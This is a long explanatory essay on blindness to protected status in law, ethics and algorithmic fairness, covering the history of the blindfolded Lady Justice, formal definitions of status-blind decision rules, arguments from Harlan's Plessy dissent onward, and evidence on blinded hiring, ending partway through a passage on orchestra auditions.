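# Blindness to protected status as a principle of justice, and its limits in algorithmic fairness

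## What blindness to protected status means, and where the blindfold came from

Statues of Lady Justice on courthouses often wear a blindfold, which people usually take to mean that a judge should decide a case without regard to who the parties are. Blindness to protected status is a narrower version of that idea, found in ethics and discrimination law. On this view, a just decision about a job, a loan or a prison sentence ignores the person's race, sex, religion, disability and other protected characteristics.

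Some defenders of blindness hold that decision-makers owe it to people to ignore protected characteristics, whatever the consequences. Others argue, more practically, that someone who does not know an applicant's race cannot act on a prejudice about it. Critics reply that ignoring status leaves existing inequality in place, and that predictions made without it can be less accurate and less fair. The dispute rests on disagreements about whether a decision can be blind when other facts reveal the same information, whether taking account of status wrongs anyone, and what the law permits. Algorithms have made the dispute easier to state, because an analyst can list an algorithm's exact inputs and count who receives each outcome.

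### The history of the blindfold

Early images of Justice had no blindfold. Roman coins from the reign of Tiberius show Justitia with her eyes open, and the historian Martin Jay, in *Must Justice Be Blind?* (1996), describes her as weighing the merits of each case with clear sight. Medieval artists also showed her with open eyes. In *Images of Justice* (1987), the legal scholars Dennis Curtis and Judith Resnik point to hundreds of statues, manuscripts and paintings of a seeing Justice from before the sixteenth century. But Plutarch wrote of judges at Thebes who had no hands, and whose chief had closed eyes. Later readers took the missing hands to mean that judges must not accept gifts, and the closed eyes to mean that nobody could sway them.

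One of the earliest known pictures of a blindfolded Justice is satirical. In a 1494 woodcut, possibly by Albrecht Dürer, for *Ship of Fools*, a book of satirical poems by the lawyer Sebastian Brant, a fool stands behind Justice and ties a cloth over her eyes. The woodcut illustrates a chapter titled "Quarreling and Going to Court" (Widener, 2011, *Justice as a Sign of the Law*), and in an edition of 1572 the fool has also pushed her off her throne. The legal scholar Desmond Manderson (2020), in *Blind Justice*, thinks the target was dishonest lawyers, at a time when professional, state-run Roman law was displacing local custom. A law book printed for the city of Bamberg in 1508 has a cruder version, in which five judges sit in blindfolds and jesters' caps under a scroll describing them as blind fools who judge contrary to what is right. Viewers of the time would have understood the satire,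 because blindfolds in their art belonged to Cupid, to Fortune, and to Synagoga, the female figure Christian sculptors used to represent Judaism as blind to the truth.

Artists then began to use the blindfold as praise, though historians differ about when. Jay puts the change at about 1530 and finds the argument for a judge who cannot be dazzled already in Andrea Alciati's book of emblems of 1531. Bern put up a fountain with a blindfolded Justice in 1543. By 1593 the blindfold was common enough for Cesare Ripa to include it in his handbook of symbols, where, according to Curtis and Resnik, it protects Justice from the "misleading evidence of the senses". Yet *Scholars examine 'Lady Justice' icon through ages, around world*, a 2010 Bend Bulletin article on Resnik and Curtis's later book *Representing Justice*, reports that they date the familiar blindfold to well into the seventeenth century,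 and adds that it was uncommon even then. These dates are compatible if Jay is dating the first favorable uses and Resnik and Curtis are dating when the blindfold became a regular part of Justice's costume. In either case, the old meaning persisted for some time.

Pieter Bruegel made his engraving *Justice* in 1559, in the middle of the change, and scholars still argue over which side he was on. A blindfolded Justice stands in a crowded town while officials torture a man on a rack in the foreground and gallows fill the background. Manderson points out that Bruegel's other Virtues are living figures in everyday scenes, whereas Justice is a statue on a pedestal, dressed up like a prop. Curtis and Resnik wonder whether she wears the blindfold to avoid seeing the injuries that others inflict in her name. In *Visions of "Justice"* (2012), a review of their later book, the New York judge Barbara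 Jaffe writes that the book separates the blindness of impartiality from the blindness of indifference. Bruegel's picture could show either.

The reason the meaning flipped is also unsettled. Jay connects the change with the Reformation, when Protestants distrusted images and resisting the lure of the eye became a virtue. Others credit the rediscovery of Plutarch. The German judge Otto Kissel, whose account Curtis and Resnik report, gives a political reason. States were replacing lay judges with trained professionals who were supposed to be independent of the ruler, and a blindfolded judge cannot see the ruler's signals about how to decide. Kissel's explanation has the advantage of giving the blindfold a specific purpose, which is to block a particular piece of information that could corrupt the decision.

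The information that the blindfold was meant to keep from judges was mostly about wealth and power. The worry that it would sway them is older than the blindfold, and another remedy was to change what the judge saw. In a twelfth-century code of Jewish law that Curtis and Resnik quote, Maimonides says that if one party is well dressed and the other poorly dressed, the judge should tell the first to dress the other like himself, or to dress like the other, before the trial begins.

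The law professor Robert Cover wrote a short myth, reprinted by Curtis and Resnik, to explain why anyone would choose the blindfold. The gods are quarreling and need an arbiter. A strong young god fears no threats but falls for a nymph, and an old, wise candidate resists every charm but trembles before a fist. Justitia steps forward and ties her own scarf over her eyes. Cover stressed that she could look but has chosen not to, and he concluded, "Procedure is the blindfold of Justice." (The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device, a "veil of ignorance", for choosing the principles of a whole society.) Cover also recognized that a judge who shuts out favoritism shuts out some insight. He pointed to the biblical story of Isaac, who was blind and blessed the wrong son. Isaac had tried to tell his sons apart by touch, but the younger one had covered his hands in goatskin.

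Jay argues that a judge who cannot see the person treats everyone as one more case under a general rule and overlooks whatever makes that person's situation different. He borrows the phrase "algorithmic justice" for this, meaning judgment by binding rules, not by software. But he does not want to simply remove the blindfold, because judges who rely on immediate impressions without general rules are easily fooled too. He prefers an image of Justice from the frontispiece of the 1567 edition of a law book by the Flemish jurist Joos de Damhouder. She has two faces, one with open eyes looking toward the hand with the sword and one with covered eyes looking toward the scales. Jay takes the two faces to stand for attention to the particular person and for impartial rules, and he thinks a legal system needs both. He mentions affirmative action, the practice of giving some weight to membership of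 a disadvantaged group, as a case where the two conflict, because efforts to redress past wrongs run up against formal procedures in the present.

The blindfold is still disputed. In October 2024 India's Supreme Court installed a new Lady Justice in its judges' library, with open eyes and holding the Constitution instead of a sword. NDTV's *Blindfold Comes Off New Justice Statue In Supreme Court* (2024) cites sources close to Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, who commissioned the statue, as saying he believed that the law is never blind and "sees everyone equally", and that India should move on from the British legacy. In Udayavani's *New 'Lady Justice' statue in SC library without blindfold and sword*, the senior advocate Rakesh Dwivedi objects that the blindfold had only ever meant blindness to bias, favoritism and prejudice. Both men want judges to treat people equally, but the blindfold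 suggests a judge who doesn't know who the parties are, while open eyes suggest one who knows and isn't swayed.

### Status, scores and blind rules

A protected status is a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or disability, that law or morality restricts as a reason for treating people differently. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on employment discrimination, lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin, while Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine characteristics, including age and pregnancy. Neither law lists wealth, which the old blindfold was chiefly meant to hide.

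Many of the decisions now in dispute involve a prediction, and increasingly a statistical model makes it. Suppose a firm runs a call center and wants to hire people who will stay for at least a year. It has records on 5,000 past employees, showing each person's typing speed, years of experience, months out of work before joining, and whether they stayed the year. A computer program searches for the formula that best predicts, from the first three facts, who stayed. This search is called training, and the resulting formula is the model. For a new applicant the model returns a score, say 0.7, which means an estimated 70 percent chance of staying. That estimate can be wrong. The firm then interviews everyone who scores at or above a threshold, say 0.6, which it chooses by weighing the risk of hiring someone who soon quits against the risk of missing a good applicant.

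The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is within a group. If 60 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women in the records stayed the year, those are the two base rates. A model has calibration within groups if its scores match the actual frequency of the outcome in every group, so that among applicants with a score of 0.7, 70 percent of the men and 70 percent of the women stay. Each group's average score must then match its base rate, so a model calibrated on these employees must give the men an average score of 0.6 and the women an average of 0.5.

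With this in hand, the definition of a blind rule is short. Write x for all the permitted facts about a person, and a for the status entry, which in the simplest case is 0 or 1 (here, 0 for a man and 1 for a woman). Write f(x,a) for the decision, with 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection. The rule is blind if

f(x,0) = f(x,1) for every set of permitted facts x.

A decision rule is blind to protected status if its decision stays the same whichever of the possible groups is entered, with everything else unchanged. A status-aware rule takes status as an input, so the entry can change the decision.

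Suppose the call center drops the model and invites anyone who types at least 50 words a minute, which is a blind rule. If the firm then lowers the minimum to 45 for women, an applicant who types 47 is rejected if male and invited if female, so f(47,0) = 0 and f(47,1) = 1. One such case violates the equation, even if nearly everybody else would get the same decision under either minimum. Decisions can also fail to be blind when a model's scores never use sex, for example if the firm sets a threshold of 0.6 for men and 0.55 for women.

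The equation compares two versions of a file that differ in only one entry. It does not compare a woman with the man she would have been, who might have gone to a different school, chosen a different first job and never taken a year off to look after a child. All of that is part of x, which stays fixed. The equation also does not limit the totals, so a blind rule can invite 80 men and 20 women from equal numbers of applicants.

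The equation also fails to separate the two Indian positions. A decision-maker who never learns an applicant's sex satisfies it, and so does one who knows the applicant's sex but never lets it affect the decision. The two differ in how anyone could check that sex played no part. An auditor with access to an algorithm can change the recorded status on thousands of files, run them again and see whether any decision changes. Nobody can do that with a judge, who will remember the first hearing. Because it is hard to test whether a person ignores status, the blindfold serves as a guarantee that they do.

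### Four things called blindness

The equation covers only one of at least four things people mean when they call a decision blind. A firm's decisions can be blind in any one of these senses without being blind in the others. The call center can serve as an example for all of them.

The simplest way to be blind to protected status is to leave it out of the decision, which is what the equation describes. For example, the application form has no box for sex, or the firm deletes the applicant's answer before the file reaches the manager or the model.

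Leaving status out of the model's training is a separate step from hiding it when judging a new applicant, because training uses the 5,000 old records. A firm can include sex in the records while the program looks for its formula, then enter the same value for every applicant, which makes the decision blind but not the training. Suppose women used to leave the call center more often because of a bad supervisor, and also had longer gaps between jobs. If the records omit sex, the program will attribute some of the women's departures to the gaps, since gaps are the closest substitute for sex in the data, and the model will mark down everyone with a gap, including men. If the records include sex, the program can attribute that part of the pattern to sex, and the weight on gaps will be closer to what a gap by itself predicts. Both models satisfy f(x,0) = f(x,1), but they will invite different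 people.

A stricter firm might also remove proxies, which are permitted pieces of information that reveal something about protected status. Likely examples are months out of work, a first name, or a degree from a women's college. This is close to what Maimonides did with the clothes. It is much more demanding, partly because months out of work may also help predict who will stay, and partly because people disagree about what counts as a proxy. The equation doesn't help here, since it holds whether or not x includes the proxies.

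The last kind is about purposes. A firm might have no aims about groups and choose its hiring rule without considering how many women the rule will bring in. The economist Glenn Loury distinguished this kind from the others in *The Anatomy of Racial Inequality* (2002). He called a policy race-blind if the people who carry it out do not use race in doing so, and race-indifferent if the people who chose its goals did not consider race in choosing them. The same distinction applies to sex and other statuses.

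Blindness and indifference can each exist without the other. If the call center's managers notice that the question about gaps screens out women, and drop it because they want to hire more of them, the new rule is blind to sex but the managers are not indifferent to it. Similarly, after a federal court barred Texas's public universities from considering race in admissions, the state legislature in 1997 guaranteed places to the top tenth of every high school's graduating class, partly to keep up the numbers of Black and Hispanic students. Admissions officers can apply that rule without knowing an applicant's race.

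Conversely, suppose the firm's records show that women who type 45 words a minute stay as long as men who type 50, so the managers lower the typing requirement for women. They use sex in every decision, but their only aim is to keep staff. Managers who want fewer women, on the other hand, could put extra weight on gaps between jobs, and their rule would satisfy the equation, as does the one that dropped the question. So an observer can't infer why someone chose a rule from whether it is blind.

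### The legal terms

Two terms in US law roughly track these differences. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of protected status. The lower typing bar for women is an example, and a court could also apply the term to the managers who weighted gaps in order to keep women out, since their reason was sex even though their formula does not include it. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens one protected group more than others without adequate justification. If the question about gaps turns away 40 of every 100 women and 10 of every 100 men, and the firm cannot show that gaps are relevant to the job, that is a disparate impact, regardless of what the managers intended.

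Much of the argument about these terms reflects two views of what equality is for. Anticlassification is the view that equality forbids sorting people by protected status, whatever the purpose. Antisubordination is the view that equality forbids practices that keep a group in a lower social position, whether or not they mention status. In the call center example, someone who holds the first view will object to the lower typing bar for women even if it corrects for years of unfair hiring, but will not object in principle to an honest question about gaps. Someone who holds the second view may accept the lower bar, and will want to know how the question about gaps affects women who left work to raise children.

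## The case that justice requires ignoring protected status

People who object to a lower typing requirement for women, even one that makes up for years of unfair hiring, usually think the firm owes every applicant a decision that ignores sex. Most of the arguments for that view come from disputes about race, and the best-known statement of it is in a US Supreme Court justice's dissent.

### Harlan's dissent

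In Plessy v. Ferguson (1896), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law requiring separate railway cars for Black and white passengers. Justice John Marshall Harlan, a former slaveholder from Kentucky, was the only dissenter. He wrote, "Our Constitution is color-blind, and neither knows nor tolerates classes among citizens."

The idea is older than the phrase. The law professor Andrew Kull traced its history in *The Color-Blind Constitution* (1992), which the legal scholar Garrett Epps (1994) summarizes and disputes in *Of Constitutional Seances and Color-Blind Ghosts*. In 1849 the abolitionist Charles Sumner opposed Boston's segregated schools, arguing that government had no discretion to draw racial distinctions at all. During the Civil War another abolitionist, Wendell Phillips, drafted a constitutional amendment under which no state could "make any distinction among its citizens on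 account of race and color". Congress rejected similar wording for the Fourteenth Amendment, partly because it would have forced Northern states to repeal their own discriminatory laws. Kull nevertheless claims that for about 125 years, until the late 1960s, the civil rights movement consistently sought a law that treated individuals without regard to race. Harlan's defenders still make that claim, and Somin (2026), in *A Colorblind Constitution Is Not Just a Partisan Pet Project*, calls Harlan's vision a "moral North Star" for the movement.

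Critics think Harlan meant something narrower. In *The Acontextual Illusion of a Color-Blind Constitution*, the law professor Bryan Fair (1993) notes that Harlan begins the paragraph by saying that white people are the dominant race in America and will probably remain so, and that just before the famous line he writes, "There is no caste here." Fair concludes that Harlan's target was caste, and that it is a stretch to use his words against measures meant to end it. The same opinion describes the Chinese as a race so different that the United States did not let them become citizens. Teaching American History's *Can the Constitution Be Colorblind?* defends Harlan, arguing that he answered Plessy's claim to equal treatment better than the majority did.

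Harlan's text fits both anticlassification and antisubordination. He did not need to choose between them, because the Louisiana law sorted people by race and kept one race down by doing so. The choice matters only when a law does one without the other, and citing Harlan does not settle those cases. Defenders of blindness have offered at least four arguments for it, which often appear in the same judicial opinion. These arguments differ in whether they would still hold if blindness had harmful effects.

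### Like cases

The simplest argument is that justice requires treating like cases alike, and that two people who differ only in race or sex are alike in every way that matters. A just decision-maker must therefore treat them the same, so that f(x,0) = f(x,1).

Almost everyone accepts the like-cases principle, but it gives little guidance until someone specifies which similarities count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* illustrates this with scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The principle could require that people who are equally likely to reoffend get the same score, or that people with the same score be equally likely to reoffend. A score can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. So the argument for ignoring protected status depends almost entirely on the claim that such status is not a relevant difference.

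The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom described a society in which that claim would be completely true. Under the "assimilationist ideal" in his "Racism, Sexism, and Preferential Treatment" (1977), race would matter about as much as eye color does now. Nobody's right to vote depends on eye color, universities don't set aside places for it, and people rarely choose their friends or spouses by it. But Wasserstrom presented this as one possible picture of a good society. He treated what race means in society today and which means of changing it are fair as two further questions. He also defended preferential treatment for Black applicants, since a person can want race to become like eye color and still think that ignoring it today is a mistake.

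In *Blackness Visible* (1998), the philosopher Charles Mills imagines a society that gives everyone a "quace", a label such as Q1 or Q3 that appears on official documents and affects nothing else. If a clerk entered the wrong one, it would matter no more than an error in a passport number. Race in the United States is not irrelevant in the way quace is, because people have attached consequences to it for centuries, and those consequences show up in the data that decision-makers use.

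This is a problem for the argument whenever status predicts something. Suppose the call center's bad supervisor is still there, so that women leave more often than men with the same typing speed, experience and gaps between jobs. A man and a woman whose files differ only in sex then differ in their chance of staying, which is what the firm is trying to predict. The like-cases principle, applied to that chance, seems to support using sex.

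The defender's best reply is that a trait can predict an outcome without weakening anyone's claim. Being a woman doesn't make anyone less deserving of a job, and a woman who would have stayed loses out because of a supervisor's behavior toward other women. That seems right, but most status-aware rules don't assume otherwise. The law professor Benjamin Eidelson observes in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020) that actual affirmative-action and integration policies are rarely based on the claim that race affects what a person deserves. They use race as an imperfect sign of something that does matter, such as disadvantage, or as a means of integrating a school. Many facts that decision-makers are permitted to use also have no bearing on desert. Someone who was out of work for six months because of an illness is no less deserving than someone who wasn't, yet the firm counts the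 gap.

A defender can also say that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whose example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, points to airport security, which scans everyone's bags even though some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying a weapon. The example counters the view that the like-cases principle requires us to act on every difference that predicts something. But showing that it can be fair to ignore a difference doesn't establish that we must always ignore protected status.

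The argument is also much stronger for some protected characteristics than for others. Race comes closest to being irrelevant to most jobs and loans. Sex matters when a doctor decides whom to screen for cervical cancer. Ignoring a disability can be unjust, because an employer who disregards an applicant's use of a wheelchair might hold her interview in a room she can reach only by stairs.

Suppose leaving out status makes predictions less accurate. If "irrelevant" means that status adds no information, the drop in accuracy is evidence that status was relevant, and the argument fails in the cases where its defenders most need it. If it means that status gives nobody a weaker claim, the argument still holds, but it doesn't explain why the firm may use an illness but not sex. Many defenders look for that explanation in the idea of treating people as individuals.

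### The right to be treated as an individual

On this argument, each person has a claim to be judged by her own conduct and qualities. An employer who uses her sex judges her partly by what other women have done, which wrongs her even if the statistics are accurate. Justice Anthony Kennedy gave a version of this argument in Rice v. Cayetano (2000), when the Supreme Court struck down a Hawaii law that used ancestry to restrict who could vote in an election. He wrote that it "demeans the dignity and worth of a person to be judged by ..." instead of by merit. The argument differs from a complaint about bad social consequences because, as Eidelson notes, it identifies a particular person who is wronged every time. If the argument succeeds, it would therefore hold even when ignoring protected status has worse social consequences.

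*Differences That Make a Difference*, an essay on computer profiling, describes a well-qualified young woman facing an employer who expects women to leave to raise children, something she has never considered doing. "Don't judge me by my group!" she says. Her complaint is easy to sympathize with, but, as the essay also points out, using visible facts about groups to predict what individuals will do is a universal part of human thinking, with or without a computer.

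Schauer made this point at length in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Insurers charge young drivers more because other young drivers have crashed. Even a typing test is useful only because fast typists have tended to do the job well. The call center's blind model scores every applicant using data on 5,000 strangers, and even without the sex column, it scores a woman with a gap in her work history by what other people with gaps did. The law allows much of this. In New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer (1979), the Supreme Court let the authority refuse to hire anyone taking methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction, though it remarked that assessing each applicant individually would probably have been wiser.

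If treating people as individuals means avoiding generalizations, then nobody does it. A more modest definition is making decisions in finer detail. Eidelson calls this the thin sense, and says it applies to dogs as well as people. A city treats dogs as individuals in this sense if it tests each one for aggression instead of banning certain breeds. Finer detail is often useful, but whether it justifies the effort depends on how burdensome the tests are and how much harm mistakes do. The thin sense also gives no reason to single out race. A hiring rule that considers sex along with ten other facts is more detailed than one that considers the ten facts alone.

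In 2011, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defined treating someone as an individual as letting all the relevant information reasonably available to you, including statistical information, inform how you treat her. Munch and Knudsen quote and criticize this definition in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*. Under his definition, the argument for blindness is reversed, because a firm that discards relevant information about an applicant's sex fails to treat her as an individual.

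Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen turns a complaint about a particular kind of disrespect into a general duty to be careful with evidence. A banker who skips a page of a loan file is careless but does not obviously demean the borrower. Eidelson proposes that people are individuals, in the morally relevant sense, because they are autonomous, able to make choices and shape their own lives and characters. To respect that autonomy, a decision-maker must give reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of the choices through which a person has defined herself. This does not require ignoring other true and relevant facts.

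In an example from Munch and Knudsen, Muhammad applies to a prestigious college. Parker, the head of admissions, glances at his CV and discards it, because the name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate and Parker doesn't want to risk the college's reputation. On Eidelson's account, Parker wrongs Muhammad by ignoring the CV, a record of what Muhammad had chosen to do with his life. The account also condemns some decisions that have nothing to do with protected status, such as rejecting a would-be lawyer for an old conviction despite obvious evidence that he has reformed. But it permits a college to consider race along with everything else in the file.

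Judging people by what they achieved may even require taking account of their protected status. If a supervisor rates women lower than men for the same work, a manager has to consider a woman's sex when using her rating to judge what she achieved. A manager who ignores it will mistake the effect of the supervisor's prejudice for worse work.

Eidelson applies this to the Supreme Court's often repeated slogan that government must treat citizens as individuals and not as "simply components of a racial, religious, sexual or national class". He thinks the slogan is plausible only because of the word "simply". With that word, the slogan forbids only reducing a person to her race, so a decision-maker can still consider her race together with her choices. Justice Clarence Thomas, the Court's most persistent advocate of color-blindness, leaves the word out. Without it, the slogan does require blindness,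 but it loses what made it sound obvious. The law professor Patrick Shin (2016) similarly concludes that the right to individual treatment does not require blindness to groups.

Munch and Knudsen criticize Eidelson's account without defending blindness. They argue that it makes the group almost incidental. Treating Muhammad as a piece of furniture would ignore his autonomy too, but it would be odd for him to complain that he'd been treated as a member of a group. They also say that someone can violate your autonomy, for example by locking you up, and still see you as an individual. They propose focusing instead on agency, the capacity to act on one's own beliefs, desires and intentions. A committee or a sports team can be an agent in this sense, but a race or a sex can't, so in their view someone who judges a person by race without also looking for evidence of her own intentions misses her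 individuality. Both accounts forbid judging someone by status alone, but neither forbids giving status some weight alongside evidence of what she has done.

A defender could reply that nobody chooses their race, whereas typing speed and work experience are partly the result of choices. But people don't choose their height or their parents' address either, and a rule that allowed only chosen facts would have to exclude those too. A better reply, which explains why race is special, appeals to history. Governments used racial classification for so long to mark some people as inferior that its official use, unlike a typing test, now carries that insult whatever the official intends. Eidelson takes this reply seriously, and compares official racial classification to a raised middle finger, which is rude only because people understand it to be. But he adds that such a convention can change, and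 that a court which enforces blindness for this reason should do so "with regret rather than indignation" and avoid making the insult worse, for instance by likening affirmative action to apartheid.

So the objection about generalizations defeats the only form of the individuality argument that could justify blindness whatever the consequences. The remaining form bans judging people by status alone. A hiring model that used only age and sex would violate that ban, and so would a blind model that used only applicants' postcodes, for much the same reason.

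### Distrust of officials

The argument from distrust is that officials who are free to classify by race when they see a good reason have often abused that freedom, and that courts have been bad at telling good reasons from bad ones at the time. If so, banning all racial classifications will do less harm than judging them one at a time, even though the ban will rule out some that are harmless or useful. This argument does not depend on every racial classification wronging someone.

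According to Epps, Kull reads Harlan's dissent as a response to a majority that asked whether separating passengers was reasonable and decided that it was. Kull thinks the Court has asked the same question since Plessy, and only its opinion about what is reasonable has changed. He thinks complete prohibition is the only logical alternative.

The strongest evidence comes from the Second World War. In 1942 the US Army began ordering people of Japanese ancestry to leave the West Coast, and the government confined about 120,000 of them in camps, most of them American citizens. When the Supreme Court upheld a curfew on them in 1943, it called distinctions based on ancestry "odious to a free people". In Korematsu v. United States (1944) it declared that laws restricting a single racial group were "immediately suspect" and that courts must give them "the most rigid scrutiny". The Court then upheld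 the removal, so even judges who had just announced a very demanding test allowed one of the worst racial classifications in American history. Nearly forty years later a federal judge overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction after finding that the government had withheld evidence undermining its claim of military necessity.

Thomas applied this lesson to well-meant policies in Parents Involved (2007), which concerned school districts in Seattle and Louisville that used race in assigning pupils to keep their schools integrated. He wrote that history has taught us to "beware of elites bearing racial theories". Officials tend to think their own theory is benign, and the majority in Plessy thought Louisiana was promoting comfort and public order.

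One objection is that even a rule without exceptions depends on judges to enforce it. Fair quotes Kull's admission that, realistically, any constitutional guarantee will bend if most of the Court believes the country faces "imminent peril", as most of the Court did in 1944. Fair asks why, if emergencies justify exceptions, lasting racial inequality doesn't count as an emergency. A defender can answer that a flat ban would still have helped, because a judge who wanted to uphold the removal of Japanese Americans would have had to break the rule openly, whereas a judge applying a test that weighs reasons can claim to be following it.

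Epps instead proposes a rule forbidding any government action that creates or supports a caste. Under this rule, courts would have struck down both the Louisiana law and the removal of Japanese Americans, and measures that help Black citizens would be allowed. This is a serious answer to Kull's claim that there is no principled middle ground. But it relies on judges to recognize a caste, and the majority in Plessy denied that segregation implied anyone's inferiority. A distrustful person will prefer a rule that judges can apply without deciding which group is dominant.

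The argument against letting rules use race at all may be weaker when a formula makes the decision. Whether hiding names makes recruiters less biased is a separate question. An official with discretion can give race a lot of weight in one file and none in the next, and nobody will know. If the call center publishes a threshold of 0.6 for men and 0.55 for women, the difference is the same for everyone. An auditor can check this by rerunning the files, and can compare the firm's reason for the difference with the records of who stayed. Nobody tested the Army's claims about disloyalty this way before it acted.

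But the Louisiana railway law was public and precise, and the Army posted its removal orders on walls and telephone poles. Openness does little to stop an abuse that most people support. Officials still have to choose the categories, the outcome to predict and the size of any adjustment, so the discretion moves from the person reading the file to the person designing the formula. Publishing and testing the formula helps prevent secret favoritism in individual cases, but it helps prevent abuse by the designers only if someone independent can check their reasons and reject the formula.

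A person who accepts blindness out of distrust expects it to do some harm, as any strict rule does, but argues that allowing exceptions would do more. That claim could turn out to be false, as Kull seems to accept. In a passage that both reviewers quote, he writes that before the Supreme Court adopted a color-blind rule, the justices would need to be persuaded that racial preferences are not indispensable to the nation's obligations to Black citizens, and that such preferences do more harm than good. He even allows that a preference for the descendants of slaves might be "unjust, but less unjust than doing nothing", and admits the "moral awkwardness" of asking Black Americans to be content with nondiscrimination. Fair reads this as nearly conceding that such preferences are defensible.

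### Citizens and blocs

The last argument is that when a government hands out benefits or burdens by race, citizens have a reason to think of themselves as members of a race and to compete as one. People who see each other as members of rival groups find it harder to treat each other as equal citizens. A government that cares about equal citizenship should therefore not classify by race, even where a particular classification does no other harm.

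The clearest example is a Louisiana law that required ballots to state the race of every candidate. The law applied equally to Black and white candidates, and it didn't give anyone an office or take away anyone's vote. Civil rights lawyers challenged it using Harlan's phrase, and in Anderson v. Martin (1964) the Supreme Court struck it down because the labels encouraged people to vote by race.

Modern defenders extend this to classifications with better aims. In a 2003 case about law school admissions, Thomas wrote that when government puts citizens on "racial registers" and makes race relevant to benefits or burdens, "it demeans us all". In Shaw v. Reno (1993), white voters challenged a North Carolina plan that created a second majority-Black congressional district, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned that such plans could "balkanize us into competing racial factions". Epps thinks her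 opinion misused the word "segregate", because the voting-age population of the challengers' district was almost evenly split between the two races, at 54 percent Black.

The writer Coleman Hughes makes the broadest version of the case in *The End of Race Politics* (2024). He defines color-blindness as treating people without regard to race in both public policy and private life, and he says this doesn't mean pretending not to notice race. He would base policies that address disadvantage on income instead of race. He argues that income tracks disadvantage better and that such policies would not sort anyone by ancestry. By including private life, he goes further than Harlan, who was writing about law, and comes close to Wasserstrom's society in which race is like eye color. But Wasserstrom, unlike Hughes, did not treat blindness as the way to reach that society.

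Much of this depends on a factual claim, that official categories make people think in blocs more than they otherwise would. The blocs existed before affirmative action. Fair writes of drivers of empty taxis who left him standing in the street and motel clerks who turned him away when they had rooms. They could see his race without any official category, and a color-blind government would not have changed that. Kull complains that race now affects an unprecedented range of social dealings, but Epps points out that race once decided whether a person could be bought and sold, and until the 1950s it decided whether many Americans could vote and whom they could marry.

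The defender's best answer is that government can make the blocs worse even if it didn't create them, and that it can at least stop doing so. Supporters of color-blindness disagree about when it should stop. The Christian Science Monitor's *For Discrimination*, a review of law professor Randall Kennedy's book of the same name, describes how he divides them into "immediatists" such as Thomas, who want officials to stop using race now, and "gradualists" such as O'Connor, who think the country isn't ready yet but will be. Kennedy disagrees with both because he thinks the Fourteenth Amendment promises equal protection, not color-blindness. Still, his division shows that agreeing on color-blindness as a goal settles little about what a college or an employer should do this year.

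When applied to algorithms, the argument about blocs conflicts with the one about distrust. People learn little from a status entry that only a computer reads, though someone still has to ask them for it. If the call center keeps its two thresholds secret, few applicants will come to think of themselves as members of a bloc, but nobody outside can check for abuse. If it publishes them, auditors can check, but every applicant learns that the firm sorts by sex and how large the resulting advantage is. The firm could try to explain the difference, for example by showing that women with a score of 0.55 have stayed as often as men with 0.6. It could find out by asking applicants whether they believe the explanation or remember only that there were two numbers. If they mostly believed it, the argument about blocs would give the firm little reason to accept a large loss of accuracy to keep a single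 threshold.

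## The case that hiding status protects people from biased decision-makers

A recruiter may follow a rule that never mentions sex and still mark women down, perhaps without noticing. The practical case for blindness is that a recruiter who can't tell which applicants are women can't act on a prejudice against them. This argument requires only that applicants get better decisions from someone who doesn't know their sex. A person can accept it and still think that sex is relevant to the job, or that using it wrongs no one if the results are good. Researchers have tested whether blindness improves decisions about musicians, job applicants and criminal suspects, and the results differ a great deal.

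### Choosing not to know

Psychologists use the term "deliberate ignorance" for the choice not to seek out available information. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) gives the example of people who decided, after German reunification, not to read the files that East Germany's secret police had kept on them. Some of them, including the West German novelist Günter Grass, did not want to learn who had informed on them. Knowing would have turned them against that person, possibly unfairly, since they couldn't know whether the informer had acted out of conviction or under threat.

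Similarly, US courts usually keep a defendant's earlier convictions from jurors deciding guilt, because knowing about them could bias the verdict. But courts treat the same convictions as necessary information when a judge sets the sentence.

The case for hiding status depends on doubting that people can disregard what they know, since simply telling them to do so would be easier. Hertwig and colleagues mention a suggestion that organizations rarely use blinding partly because they assume people can do this. Choosing not to know isn't always admirable, though. Hertwig and colleagues also mention people in authority at schools and sports organizations who seem to have willfully ignored signs of child abuse.

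A little algebra shows when hiding status should help. Suppose a recruiter gives each file an honest rating q, from 0 to 100, and then takes off b points if the applicant is a woman. A recruiter who can't see the applicant's sex can still guess. Write p for how likely the recruiter thinks it is, given everything else in the file, that the applicant is a woman. The rating is then roughly

q − b × p.

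A recruiter's score for an applicant can be modeled as q − bp, where q is the recruiter's estimate of merit, b is the penalty for being a woman, and p is the probability the recruiter assigns to the applicant being a woman. If b is 10 and nothing in the files hints at sex, p is one half for everybody. Each applicant then loses 5 points, so q alone determines their ranking. If b is zero, there is no bias to remove, and if b is negative, because the recruiter favors women, hiding sex takes that advantage away. If the file shows that an applicant went to a women's college, p is close to 1, and she still loses nearly all of the 10 points. Hiding sex can also make q less accurate, because an honest reader sometimes needs to know who the applicant is to understand the file.

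Hiding status protects people when the decision-maker is biased against them, can't guess their status from the rest of the file, and doesn't need to know it to interpret the rest correctly.

### Musicians behind a screen

The most famous evidence comes from American symphony orchestras. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) reports that none of the five highest-ranked orchestras had more than 12 percent women until about 1980. Many renowned conductors had said women played worse than men. Zubin Mehta, who led the Los Angeles and New York orchestras, is credited with saying, "I just don't think women should be in an orchestra."

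In the 1970s and 1980s most major orchestras began having candidates play behind a heavy cloth or a partition, at least in the first round. Some rolled out a carpet so the jury couldn't hear what kind of shoes the candidate wore. Where there was no carpet, the personnel manager might ask a woman to take off her shoes and make the footsteps himself.

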